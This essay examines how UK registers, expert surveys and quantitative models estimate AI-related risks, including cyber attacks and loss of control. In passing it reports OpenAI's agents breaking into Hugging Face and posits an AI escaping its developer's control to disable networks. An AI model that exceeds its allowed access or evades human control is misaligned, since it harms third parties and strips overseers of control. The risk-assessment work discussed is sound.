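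Some entries may also overlap. The register lists the loss of drinking water separately from a cyber attack on water infrastructure, but a successful attack could count as both. *National Security* (Jarvis, 2026), a Cabinet Office minister's written answer to Parliament, states that policy makers are encouraged to identify linked and compound risks at every update. An auditor would also need to know whether the estimated chance of losing drinking water includes losses caused by cyber attacks.

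The detail in the scenarios helps planners but makes the scenarios harder to score. In the register's pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill. In its river-flooding scenario, a flood lasts two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off services such as electricity for several weeks. If a new disease made 35% of people ill, or a flood lasted nine days, the scenario would not strictly have happened, although most people would say that the government had foreseen it. Real disasters almost never match a written scenario in every detail, so a strict scorer would find nearly all the probabilities too high. A more lenient scorer would have to decide, preferably before the disaster, how closely an event must match the scenario.

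The government also groups some of its most sensitive risks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition, explains that each group's position on the risk matrix is the average of its members' scores. Suppose a group contains three attacks with chances of 0.1%, 0.5% and 20%, which score 1, 2 and 4. The average is about 2.3, which a reader would probably take to mean a chance of around 1% or less, but the chance of at least one attack is over 20%. In the 2025 edition, the average likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell from 4 to 3, but readers could not tell which attacks had become less likely.

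The government explains how long its windows are but not when they start. Officials completed the assessments behind the August 2023 edition in 2022, so part of a two-year window may have passed before the public saw it. They now update risks individually, and the 2025 edition lists significant changes to only 11 entries. For the others, a reader can't tell whether the window began in 2022 or later. The government can also remove an entry before its window ends. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), it has removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies because the UK now relies on them less. An auditor would still have to keep and score the old entry.

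### How AI affects the cyber ratings

The guide notes that AI can automate cyber attacks, speed them up and make them possible for more people. At each update, the officials responsible for a risk must show how AI and other long-term problems affect it. AI should therefore already have influenced the ratings for cyber attacks, but the published bands don't show by how much.

A risk could become much more likely without its score changing. As an illustration, suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that someone intends a serious attack on a data centre, a 25% chance that the attacker is capable of it and a 50% chance that the defences fail. The government does not say how it combines these three factors, but multiplying them gives about 6%. If better AI tools raise the second figure to 80%, the result more than triples to 20%, but the score is still 4.

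Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that the UK will likely face AI cyber attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028 (ABC News, *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says*, 2026). On the official yardstick, "likely" means 55–75%. The forecast has a rough deadline but no minimum severity, so an attack that disabled a power company's website for an hour might count. The forecast is consistent with the register's 5–25% for an attack on data infrastructure, because the register describes a much more damaging event, whether or not it involves AI.

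The probability in such forecasts can easily change as people repeat them. In a June speech, the NCSC gave a similar assessment about attackers using AI against old technology in critical infrastructure by 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarised this as something that "will likely" happen, but ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes the speech as "highly likely", which means 80–90%. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief*, about the November forecast, is "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", which gives no probability. A scorer should use the original assessment.

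AI agents that act without instructions don't fit neatly into either of the register's categories. The register describes malicious threats as coming from people who seek to do harm, and non-malicious risks as including accidents and natural hazards. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it was an attack for Hugging Face but an accident for OpenAI. If officials classed a similar event as an accident, they would assess it over five years. They assess attacks over a shorter period because attacks change quickly, but that reason applies at least as strongly to AI agents.

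### Why AI itself has no percentage

The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response. The UK government covers gradual, continuing problems separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. AI is one of the 26 risks in that document, along with climate change, antimicrobial resistance and population ageing. The government argues that the "systemic and enduring nature" of these problems makes traditional probabilistic assessments less effective. It used research reviews and workshops about possible futures instead, and says the analysis "is not about predicting the future".

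The entry on AI focuses on the most advanced models. According to the entry, in the short term, AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust in government and the media, and easier access to AI could empower less sophisticated attackers. In the longer term, AI could cause unemployment, though some jobs may become accessible to more people. An AI arms race may also follow. None of these statements has a probability or a date, so no outcome could show that they were wrong. The easiest claim to check is that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months (an 8- to 16-fold increase each year), but computing power is not a direct measure of harm.

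The government has a point about gradual problems. AI would not erode public trust on a particular day, so a probability that it "happens" within five years would mean little. But officials could choose a measure and a threshold, and estimate, for example, the chance that fewer than 30% of adults will say they trust national news in a named survey in 2030. Climate change is also on the list of chronic risks, and climate scientists routinely make numerical projections of its gradual effects.

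Some AI risks could also be sudden. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and began disabling computer networks, the government would need to respond within hours. The House of Lords Library describes the likelihood and impact of losing control of AI as uncertain. It also quotes Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who in October 2025 named AI systems that evade human control as a potential future risk but added, "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios."

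The government has published very wide ranges for other risks, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain the missing percentage. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new entry on digital outages has a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. The range would be more useful if it showed which likelihood went with which impact. Still, readers can learn from it that officials are very unsure but don't consider the risk negligible. Under the register's method, officials also rate their confidence in each likelihood and impact score, based partly on the quality of the evidence. They could rate a sudden loss of control in the same way, with a wide range and low confidence.

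### The AI register that the public can't read

The government has a separate risk register for AI, which identifies individual risks to national security, the economy and society. A new team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) introduced it in 2023, according to a minister's answer to a question in Parliament (Vallance, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*).

The previous government promised to publish this register, but it remains unpublished. When an MP asked in early 2024 how many risks it contained, DSIT gave no number but said that publication would begin that spring. In December, under a new government, Vallance said only that ministers were considering how best to engage the public on AI risks.

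In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In a reply titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) said that the 2025 edition already mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that DSIT's register included loss-of-control scenarios. The new risks the government announced in July include interference in elections and cyber attacks on the police, but not loss of control. In a March answer about preparations for loss of control, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, DSIT minister Narayan (2026) acknowledged that many experts take the possibility seriously.

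Outsiders therefore know that officials have considered losing control of AI, but not whether they gave it a probability, a minimum severity or a time window. The entry might be as vague as the one in the Chronic Risks Analysis or more precise than anything in the National Risk Register. Secrecy may be justified, especially if the entries describe weaknesses in the UK's defences. But the government could publish old likelihood ratings once their time windows have ended, without the scenarios' sensitive details, or let a parliamentary committee with access to classified material privately compare the ratings with what happened.

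### "A planning tool"

The Cabinet Office describes the National Risk Register as a planning tool that "is not intended to be a prediction of future events". That description fits the scenarios, because officials choose bad versions of each risk so that hospitals, councils and companies prepare for more than a mild emergency. A flood scenario still serves that purpose if the actual flood is less serious.

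The register's method also suits planning because many disasters have similar consequences. A hospital needs a generator whether the power fails because of a storm, a faulty cable or an AI-assisted cyber attack. So the government prepares for consequences such as mass casualties and the loss of essential services, whatever causes them.

But the defence doesn't apply to the percentages, which are predictions even if the scenarios are not. The government also uses likelihood, along with impact, to decide which risks to call the most significant.

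In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the government had relied too much on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic, and had concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease rather than stopping its spread. It recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios. In the 2025 register, the government acknowledges that the pandemic scenario in editions before 2023 was based on an influenza-like illness. The government had assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. It now promises "multiple and varied scenarios".

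Better probability estimates alone would not have fixed this problem. Officials could have estimated the chance of an influenza pandemic perfectly and still prepared badly for a coronavirus. They could make a similar mistake with AI if they planned only for hostile states using it to attack power stations, and the first serious emergency came from a company's own AI agents. Officials would be less likely to miss the important scenario if they considered several with different causes. Each scenario would need its own probability, because knowing how likely a hostile state is to attack is little help in estimating how likely a company is to lose control of its agents.

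The Inquiry's criticisms also led to a debate about who should be in charge. In an update on its response to the Inquiry, the UK government decided to keep its system of lead departments but give the Cabinet Office a stronger role. Since departments also estimate the risks they own, they may be tempted to understate dangers their policies were meant to reduce, or to overstate those for which they want more money. Panels of outside experts challenge the estimates, which should help limit this bias. Scoring old estimates against outcomes would show whether any department consistently overstated or understated its risks.

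### What scenarios can do without probabilities

Around the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Government Office for Science produced scenarios describing five possible futures for AI in 2030. In one, highly capable but unpredictable models cause serious harm through misuse and accidents. In another, AI disappoints its investors. Officials can use such scenarios to test a policy against several futures. For example, a plan to retrain workers might look sensible if AI replaces many jobs but wasteful if progress stalls. Officials can learn this without agreeing on how likely either future is, and they would have struggled to agree on that in 2023.

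The Chronic Risks Analysis recommends that other organisations try a similar exercise. A group picks several risks, perhaps at random, and writes short stories about how they could combine. In one example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, and companies try to hire more security staff but can't find enough skilled people. The group discards the least challenging story, keeps the most challenging one and imagines how that story would develop over 20 years or more. The instructions tell participants not to limit themselves to what seems likely.

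That is good advice for finding weaknesses in a plan, but it makes the surviving stories a poor guide to what will happen. Detail can also make a story more convincing while making it less likely. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI leads to much more ransomware. If it does, there is a 70% chance that companies try to hire more security staff, and if they try, a 50% chance that they can't find enough. The whole story then has only a 21% chance of happening. A reader who finds each step plausible may easily think the combination is more likely than not.

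An organisation can first use scenarios to notice risks it might otherwise have missed. It can then turn the main event of a worrying scenario into a checkable statement and estimate its probability. These probabilities help it decide which risks deserve the most money.

### Two assessments beyond the UK

The International AI Safety Report 2026, supported by more than 30 nations, is an expert review of research on what general-purpose AI can do and what harm it might cause. It found no reports of fully autonomous cyber attacks. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* highlights the experts' concerns about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyber attacks. The report has a different purpose from a national register, and it does not place the risks on a common scale of likelihood and impact as the UK register does.

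The two documents would work well together. The report contains evidence that officials could use to estimate probabilities, such as studies of how well AI systems carry out each stage of an attack. The register has a format for stating those probabilities, so using it would commit a country to forecasts, which using the report alone would not. Without the report, those forecasts would have little published evidence behind them.

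An older American assessment, the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), avoided the UK's problem of having two time windows by focusing on risks within the next five years. It is a working draft that includes material from 2011. Experts from several intelligence agencies estimated how often one type of cyber attack would happen. The draft specifies that the estimate excludes espionage and attacks on defence systems, which makes it clearer what would count. It also warns that the numbers are the group's opinion and that none of the agencies had formally vetted them. The public can read what the experts were asked to estimate, but the numbers are in a classified technical report.

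## What expert surveys ask and what their answers can show

Expert surveys are mostly public, and some of them supply the probabilities that the UK government leaves out of its entry on AI. Some organisers ask experts for a ranking or a severity score, some ask for a probability with no deadline, and a few ask for the probability that a defined event will happen by a given date. Any of these answers can lead to a headline about what experts fear, but outsiders can score only the last kind against what happens.

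### How AI came fifth

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" fifth among 33 global risks over the next ten years, but outside the top ten over the next two. Both rankings come from a survey of experts from business, government, universities and civil society in August and September 2025. Respondents scored the severity of each risk from 1 (low) to 7 (high) for each period, and the Forum averaged the scores.

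The WEF asked about likelihood in a separate question, and only for 2026. Each respondent picked the one risk most likely to cause a "material crisis on a global scale" that year. The vote counts show how many respondents put each risk first, but not how likely they thought it was. If everyone gave a war a 31% chance and an AI disaster a 30% chance, the war would get every vote.

Some respondents may also have factored likelihood into their severity scores. In its overview of the method, the World Economic Forum describes the score as "likely impact (severity)". That could mean the damage a risk would do if it occurred, or that damage weighted by the risk's probability. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance might score it 7 on the first reading and 2 on the second.

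Fifth place therefore means that respondents, on average, gave AI a higher severity score for the coming decade than 28 other risks. The rank doesn't show whether they expect a disaster. It also depends on how the other risks score. Geoeconomic confrontation, for example, comes first over two years but drops out of the top ten over ten years, so every risk it falls below moves up a place. The rank also depends on how the WEF divides up the risks, because it lists misinformation and cyber insecurity separately, though AI can make both worse.

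### Extinction with and without a deadline

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One group of respondents answered the question "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." A second group answered the same question with "within the next 100 years" added at the end. A third group answered the first question with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in place of "future AI advances".

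| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Inability to control AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The median was the same with and without the time limit. The mean was 1.8 points lower with the limit, a difference that could plausibly be chance in samples of this size. Respondents may have paid little attention to the limit, or they may have believed that if AI ever causes extinction it will do so within a century, which would be reasonable for people who expected very capable AI within a few decades. The comparison can't separate these two explanations. A better test would randomly assign groups to limits of 10, 30 and 100 years, because it would be hard to justify the same answer for all three.

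The answers about losing control are harder to defend. Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction from this cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the group asked only about this cause gave a higher median and a higher mean, perhaps because a specific cause is easier to imagine. The difference between the means is too large to easily attribute to chance. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent.

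All three versions would be hard to score. Without a deadline, the absence of a disaster can never show that an answer was too high. Even with a deadline, someone would have to judge whether humanity's "disempowerment" was permanent, which might take centuries, and after an extinction no one would be alive to score the answers. A 5% chance over 100 years is about 0.05% a year if the risk is constant, so decades without a disaster would be almost no evidence against it.

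### A 69-year gap between tasks and occupations

Wording made a much larger difference when AI Impacts asked about the speed of progress. It asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

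An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't, but they mention some differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and may have thought more about physical work.

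The format of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half the participants gave the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached, while the other half gave the chance of reaching it within set numbers of years. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. Grace and colleagues combined the formats with equal weight because they had no evidence about which was more accurate. The 2047 forecast therefore depends partly on that weighting.

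Format can matter even more for tiny probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The participants were college graduates, and Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training might make them less susceptible to this effect. The experiment can't show which answer was nearer the truth. People may write "5%" when they mean "small", but examples of very rare events may also pull their answers too low.

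### A panel with deadlines

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public who have given dated forecasts about AI since 2025. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave of questions, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

One question concerned an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it occurs, has a 50% chance of coming by 2035 and a 25% chance of coming by 2031. For the experts, multiplying the medians gives a rough probability of 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

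A second question set the severity far higher, defining a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' medians.

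| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These answers rise with the length of the window, unlike the medians in the AI Impacts survey. Asking about several dates is a simple way to make respondents attend to the timeframe, since they can hardly overlook it when comparing dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' figures without the two scenarios as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The post also introduces a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks almost continuously, but their estimates of catastrophe are as hard to test as the experts'.

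Other LEAP forecasts will be testable soon. The median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. The FBI's total will show the amount reported, but someone must also decide whether AI progress was slow or rapid. If progress was somewhere in between, neither forecast applies.

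Experts on the panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because the models had already been released. The distinction would matter little to a company that depended on those models, but the rule was in place before the event, so no forecaster could argue afterwards for whichever answer suited them.

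LEAP sometimes uses a vote to settle forecasts about events that are hard to define. In the eighth wave, the experts' median forecast was an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets out what the panellists would have to agree on, including that the system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all useful non-physical work. A vote guarantees an answer, but it means forecasters must predict their colleagues' opinions as well as AI progress.

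A predicted vote share can also be mistaken for a probability. In LEAP's first wave, panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average expert's prediction for "rapid" was 23%, and the Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard pointed out that somebody who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" would answer "30%" whether they were 51% or 99% sure of it. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended treating the shares as probabilities, but the Institute later changed the wording to describe what panellists had predicted.

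A narrower survey avoids most of these problems. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These estimates include a severity, a probability, a timeframe and a condition. It would still take a long time to tell from outcomes which figure is more accurate, because 20 years without such an epidemic would favour 0.3% over 1.5% by less than 1.3 to 1. Researchers can find out much sooner whether a model has matched the virologists on the test.

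### Twenty-four risks in one survey

LEAP covers a few events in detail, while a survey linked to the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks maintained at MIT, covers 24 categories of risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this survey, a Delphi study in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts.

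For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy. These were the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments add no further safeguards:

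| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The top five severity scores are almost identical, so their order means very little. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both average 3.49, but the experts thought a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was about five percentage points more likely. Risks with the same average can differ far more than that. A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does one with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of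 experts, but not how far the experts might be from the truth.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These probabilities should not be added together. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more, but if the same disaster would count under every heading, it could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are probably correlated, and they did not ask the experts for the combined chance. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

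These figures look very high next to LEAP's results. LEAP's experts implied a chance of about 16% by 2031 for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Delphi experts gave a higher chance, over a slightly shorter period, to a catastrophe with a death threshold of a million. This may be partly because the Delphi definition includes intangible harms, which LEAP's doesn't. The Delphi figures are also averages, which a few very worried experts can pull up, while LEAP reports medians. And an event can meet either definition through $100 billion in damage instead of deaths, even though the death thresholds are so different. A reader who knows only that "experts" gave some AI disaster a 20% chance can't tell which of these events they meant.

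The Delphi forecasts have a deadline, but they would be hard to score. There is no rule for deciding whether a financial crash came from "competitive dynamics". The severity scale has a gap, because a $50 billion loss is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". The scenarios are also loosely defined. In the second, governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, and the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities falls to 12%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept that description short and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. In 2030, people could easily disagree about which scenario had come true.

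The study also did not ask how likely such disasters would be without AI. In a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post announcing the results, Vasco Grilo wondered whether the probabilities would change much if they covered disasters from any cause. If not, AI might have become associated with dangers that already existed. LEAP did ask for both estimates, and its median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI if AI progressed rapidly.

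### Who answers, and what the median hides

Of the people AI Impacts reached, 15% took part. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar outcome. The lower figure amounts to about 6% of the people reached, and nobody knows how the 85% who didn't take part would have answered. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this problem by keeping the invitations vague about the survey's topic and offering $50 for taking part, and they found no sign of a large bias in the answers they checked.

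The Delphi study had a similar response rate, 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track. Other participants nominated themselves through a public form. Participants also chose which risks they were qualified to rate, and people may well specialise in the risks that worry them most. LEAP has a different mix of experts. In its *Wave 2* (2025), 97 of the 277 worked at policy think tanks, more than the number of computer scientists or economists.

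Survey results can depend a lot on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a version of the AI Impacts question without a deadline, gave a median answer in the 40–60% band before the event, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The wording and format differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but people who attend an event on this subject are an unusual group.

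Unusual groups can still forecast well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which three-quarters put the chance of advanced AI leading to "extremely bad" outcomes above 10%. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly accurate, but that only weakly supports their estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

A median can also hide disagreement among experts. In the AI Impacts survey, the middle half of answers to the extinction question that set no deadline spanned 19 percentage points, with a median of 5% and a mean over three times as high. Suppose 51 of 100 experts give a disaster a 1% chance and 49 give it 40%. The median is 1%. If two of the 51 change their answer to 40%, the median jumps to 40%, while the mean rises only from about 20% to 21%. Publishing every answer, without names, would let readers see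 the two groups and score each answer when the deadline arrives.

### When a ranking is enough

Rankings have the advantage of being quick. World Economic Forum respondents who completed the severity section had already given 66 scores, and asking for a probability at several levels of harm would have multiplied the work. Some respondents gave up even without these extra questions. Of the 1,302 whose answers were used, 1,105 scored the severity of at least one risk, but only 738 answered the questions about how to govern the risks. Saeri and colleagues decided against splitting their 24 categories further because three rounds of questions were already a heavy burden on participants.

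A ranking can also be correct when the probabilities behind it are wrong. If every expert overstates the probability of every risk threefold, the order stays the same. An organisation that has to choose five risks to discuss at its next meeting may need only a ranking, which it can draw up in an afternoon.

The order of the risks depends on the question, even when the same people answer. The Delphi experts also named the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity. Answers about concern are especially hard to interpret. When AI Impacts asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people might have found a scenario concerning because it was likely, because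 it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers can't show which.

A ranking also cannot show how much to spend. The top risk might have a 20% or a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and it would come first either way if the other risks were smaller. Even a correct ranking by expected harm could be a poor guide to spending if nobody knows how to reduce the top risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which safeguards work or what they cost.

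They do use their results for more than ranking, arguing that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-governance frameworks and that much more action is needed. That argument requires the 10% to be roughly right. Yet they also describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies", and say that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks above or below 10%. The case for action might hold even if the figure were much too high, since even a 1% chance of a million deaths would be alarming, but the size of any error can't be determined from the survey. An easier first step for organisers would be to use the ranking to choose a handful of risks, then ask the same experts for dated probabilities of smaller events that should show up within a year or two.

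## What quantitative risk models can supply

A quantitative risk model breaks a disaster into steps, puts a number on each and combines them, whereas a survey usually asks experts for the chance of the whole disaster at once. For AI-enabled cyber crime, an expert estimates how many gangs there are, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much each successful attack costs, rather than judging whether the overall risk is "high". Investigators can check some of those numbers within a year or two, even if they can't check the total.

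### Ransomware against small firms

SaferAI, the non-profit that graded the companies' frameworks, has published models of this kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. It shows the full working for one, in which a gang of about ten people attacks a firm with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in a system exposed to the internet, copies the firm's files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

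Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly losses in a world where criminals get no real help from AI.

| Input | Most likely value | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | Given separately for each step |
| Average ransom per success | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
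| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

Multiplying 10 gangs by 200 attempts, 6.4% and roughly $0.8 million gives about $102 million a year.

Each input has its own chain of reasoning. To count the gangs, the researchers started with about 700 groups and individuals who use rented ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 40% of those gangs attacked firms of this size, that 40% of those attackers both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of that last group got in through this kind of flaw. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten.

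The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, such as getting into the network (60%), running malicious code (50%) and gaining administrator rights (70%). Each figure is the probability that a step succeeds if the previous one did. Small errors can compound, so if all nine figures were a tenth too high, the product would be more than twice what it should be.

For the number of attempts, Murray and colleagues had three estimates: 150 from the gang's likely workload, 350 from records of past successes and 400 from how often a gang would need a payout to stay motivated. They chose 200, which implies about 13 successful attacks per gang each year. But the records of past successes suggested three or four per person, or about 35 per gang. A reader who trusts those records could reasonably argue that the losses should be almost three times as large, which would not be possible if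 the risk were only rated "high".

### Adding AI

AI can increase the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds or the harm that each success does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) expresses the added yearly harm for each type of attack as

(*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁) − (*N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀),

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance of success and *h* the harm per success, with AI (1) and without it (0). Suppose AI raised the attempts in the ransomware scenario from 2,000 to 3,000 a year and the success rate from 6.4% to 8%. Expected losses would rise from $102 million to $192 million, so AI would add $90 million.

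Murray and colleagues estimated the figures for attacks that use AI by linking them to two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For example, they asked experts how many gangs would make such attacks if AI could solve a given task and all easier ones. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had earlier tried this approach on one step of a six-step attack.

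The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their answers and gave a second set. The ransomware model alone needed 50 such estimates from each expert in each round.

To save time, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios, and for the ransomware scenario as well so that they could compare the two methods. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst. A computer then drew 100,000 random combinations of inputs from the ranges and calculated the yearly loss for each. These are the results for the ransomware scenario with the simulated experts:

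| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Models that solve every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million is almost the same as the $102 million without AI, but the two figures aren't comparable. The earlier figure multiplies the most likely inputs and ignores the ranges around them, which extend much further above those inputs than below. Murray and colleagues calculate the average of such a range by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then dividing by six. For example, if the lowest, most likely and highest possible numbers of gangs were 1, 10 and 40, the average would be 13.5. When they compared averages with and without AI, they found that the models of October 2025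 increased the risk in this scenario.

The range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion reflects the simulated experts' uncertainty about the average yearly loss, not how much losses would vary from year to year or the chance of a single billion-dollar attack. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount, which would require an exceedance curve. They also suspect that their method misses some of the most extreme losses.

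The simulated experts may have set the whole range too low. Their probabilities were within 6 percentage points of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase total losses far more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons by over ten times as much.

In two other scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI of October 2025 reduced the risk. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools could hinder skilled attackers, but part of the apparent fall in risk came from the method, because they also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

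These results also depend on the assumptions that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. The first row describes models that are now more than a year old. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the results more useful for comparing risks.

### A risk tolerance with numbers

An estimate in dollars per year is more useful with a limit to compare it to. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose that AI developers state their risk tolerance as probability times severity, per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a described scenario with a numerical probability. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure.

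The developer then turns the tolerance into two kinds of threshold. One applies to a risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and the other to a control indicator, such as the share of harmful requests that safeguards block. From the tolerance and the model's score, the developer can use a risk model to calculate the minimum strength the safeguards need.

Suppose the tolerance is $50 million a year in added losses, and a model with a certain score would add $500 million if criminals could use it freely. The safeguards would have to prevent 90% of that harm. For a stronger model that would add $2 billion, the safeguards would have to prevent 97.5%. Campos and colleagues propose that the company halt development if it can't reach the required level.

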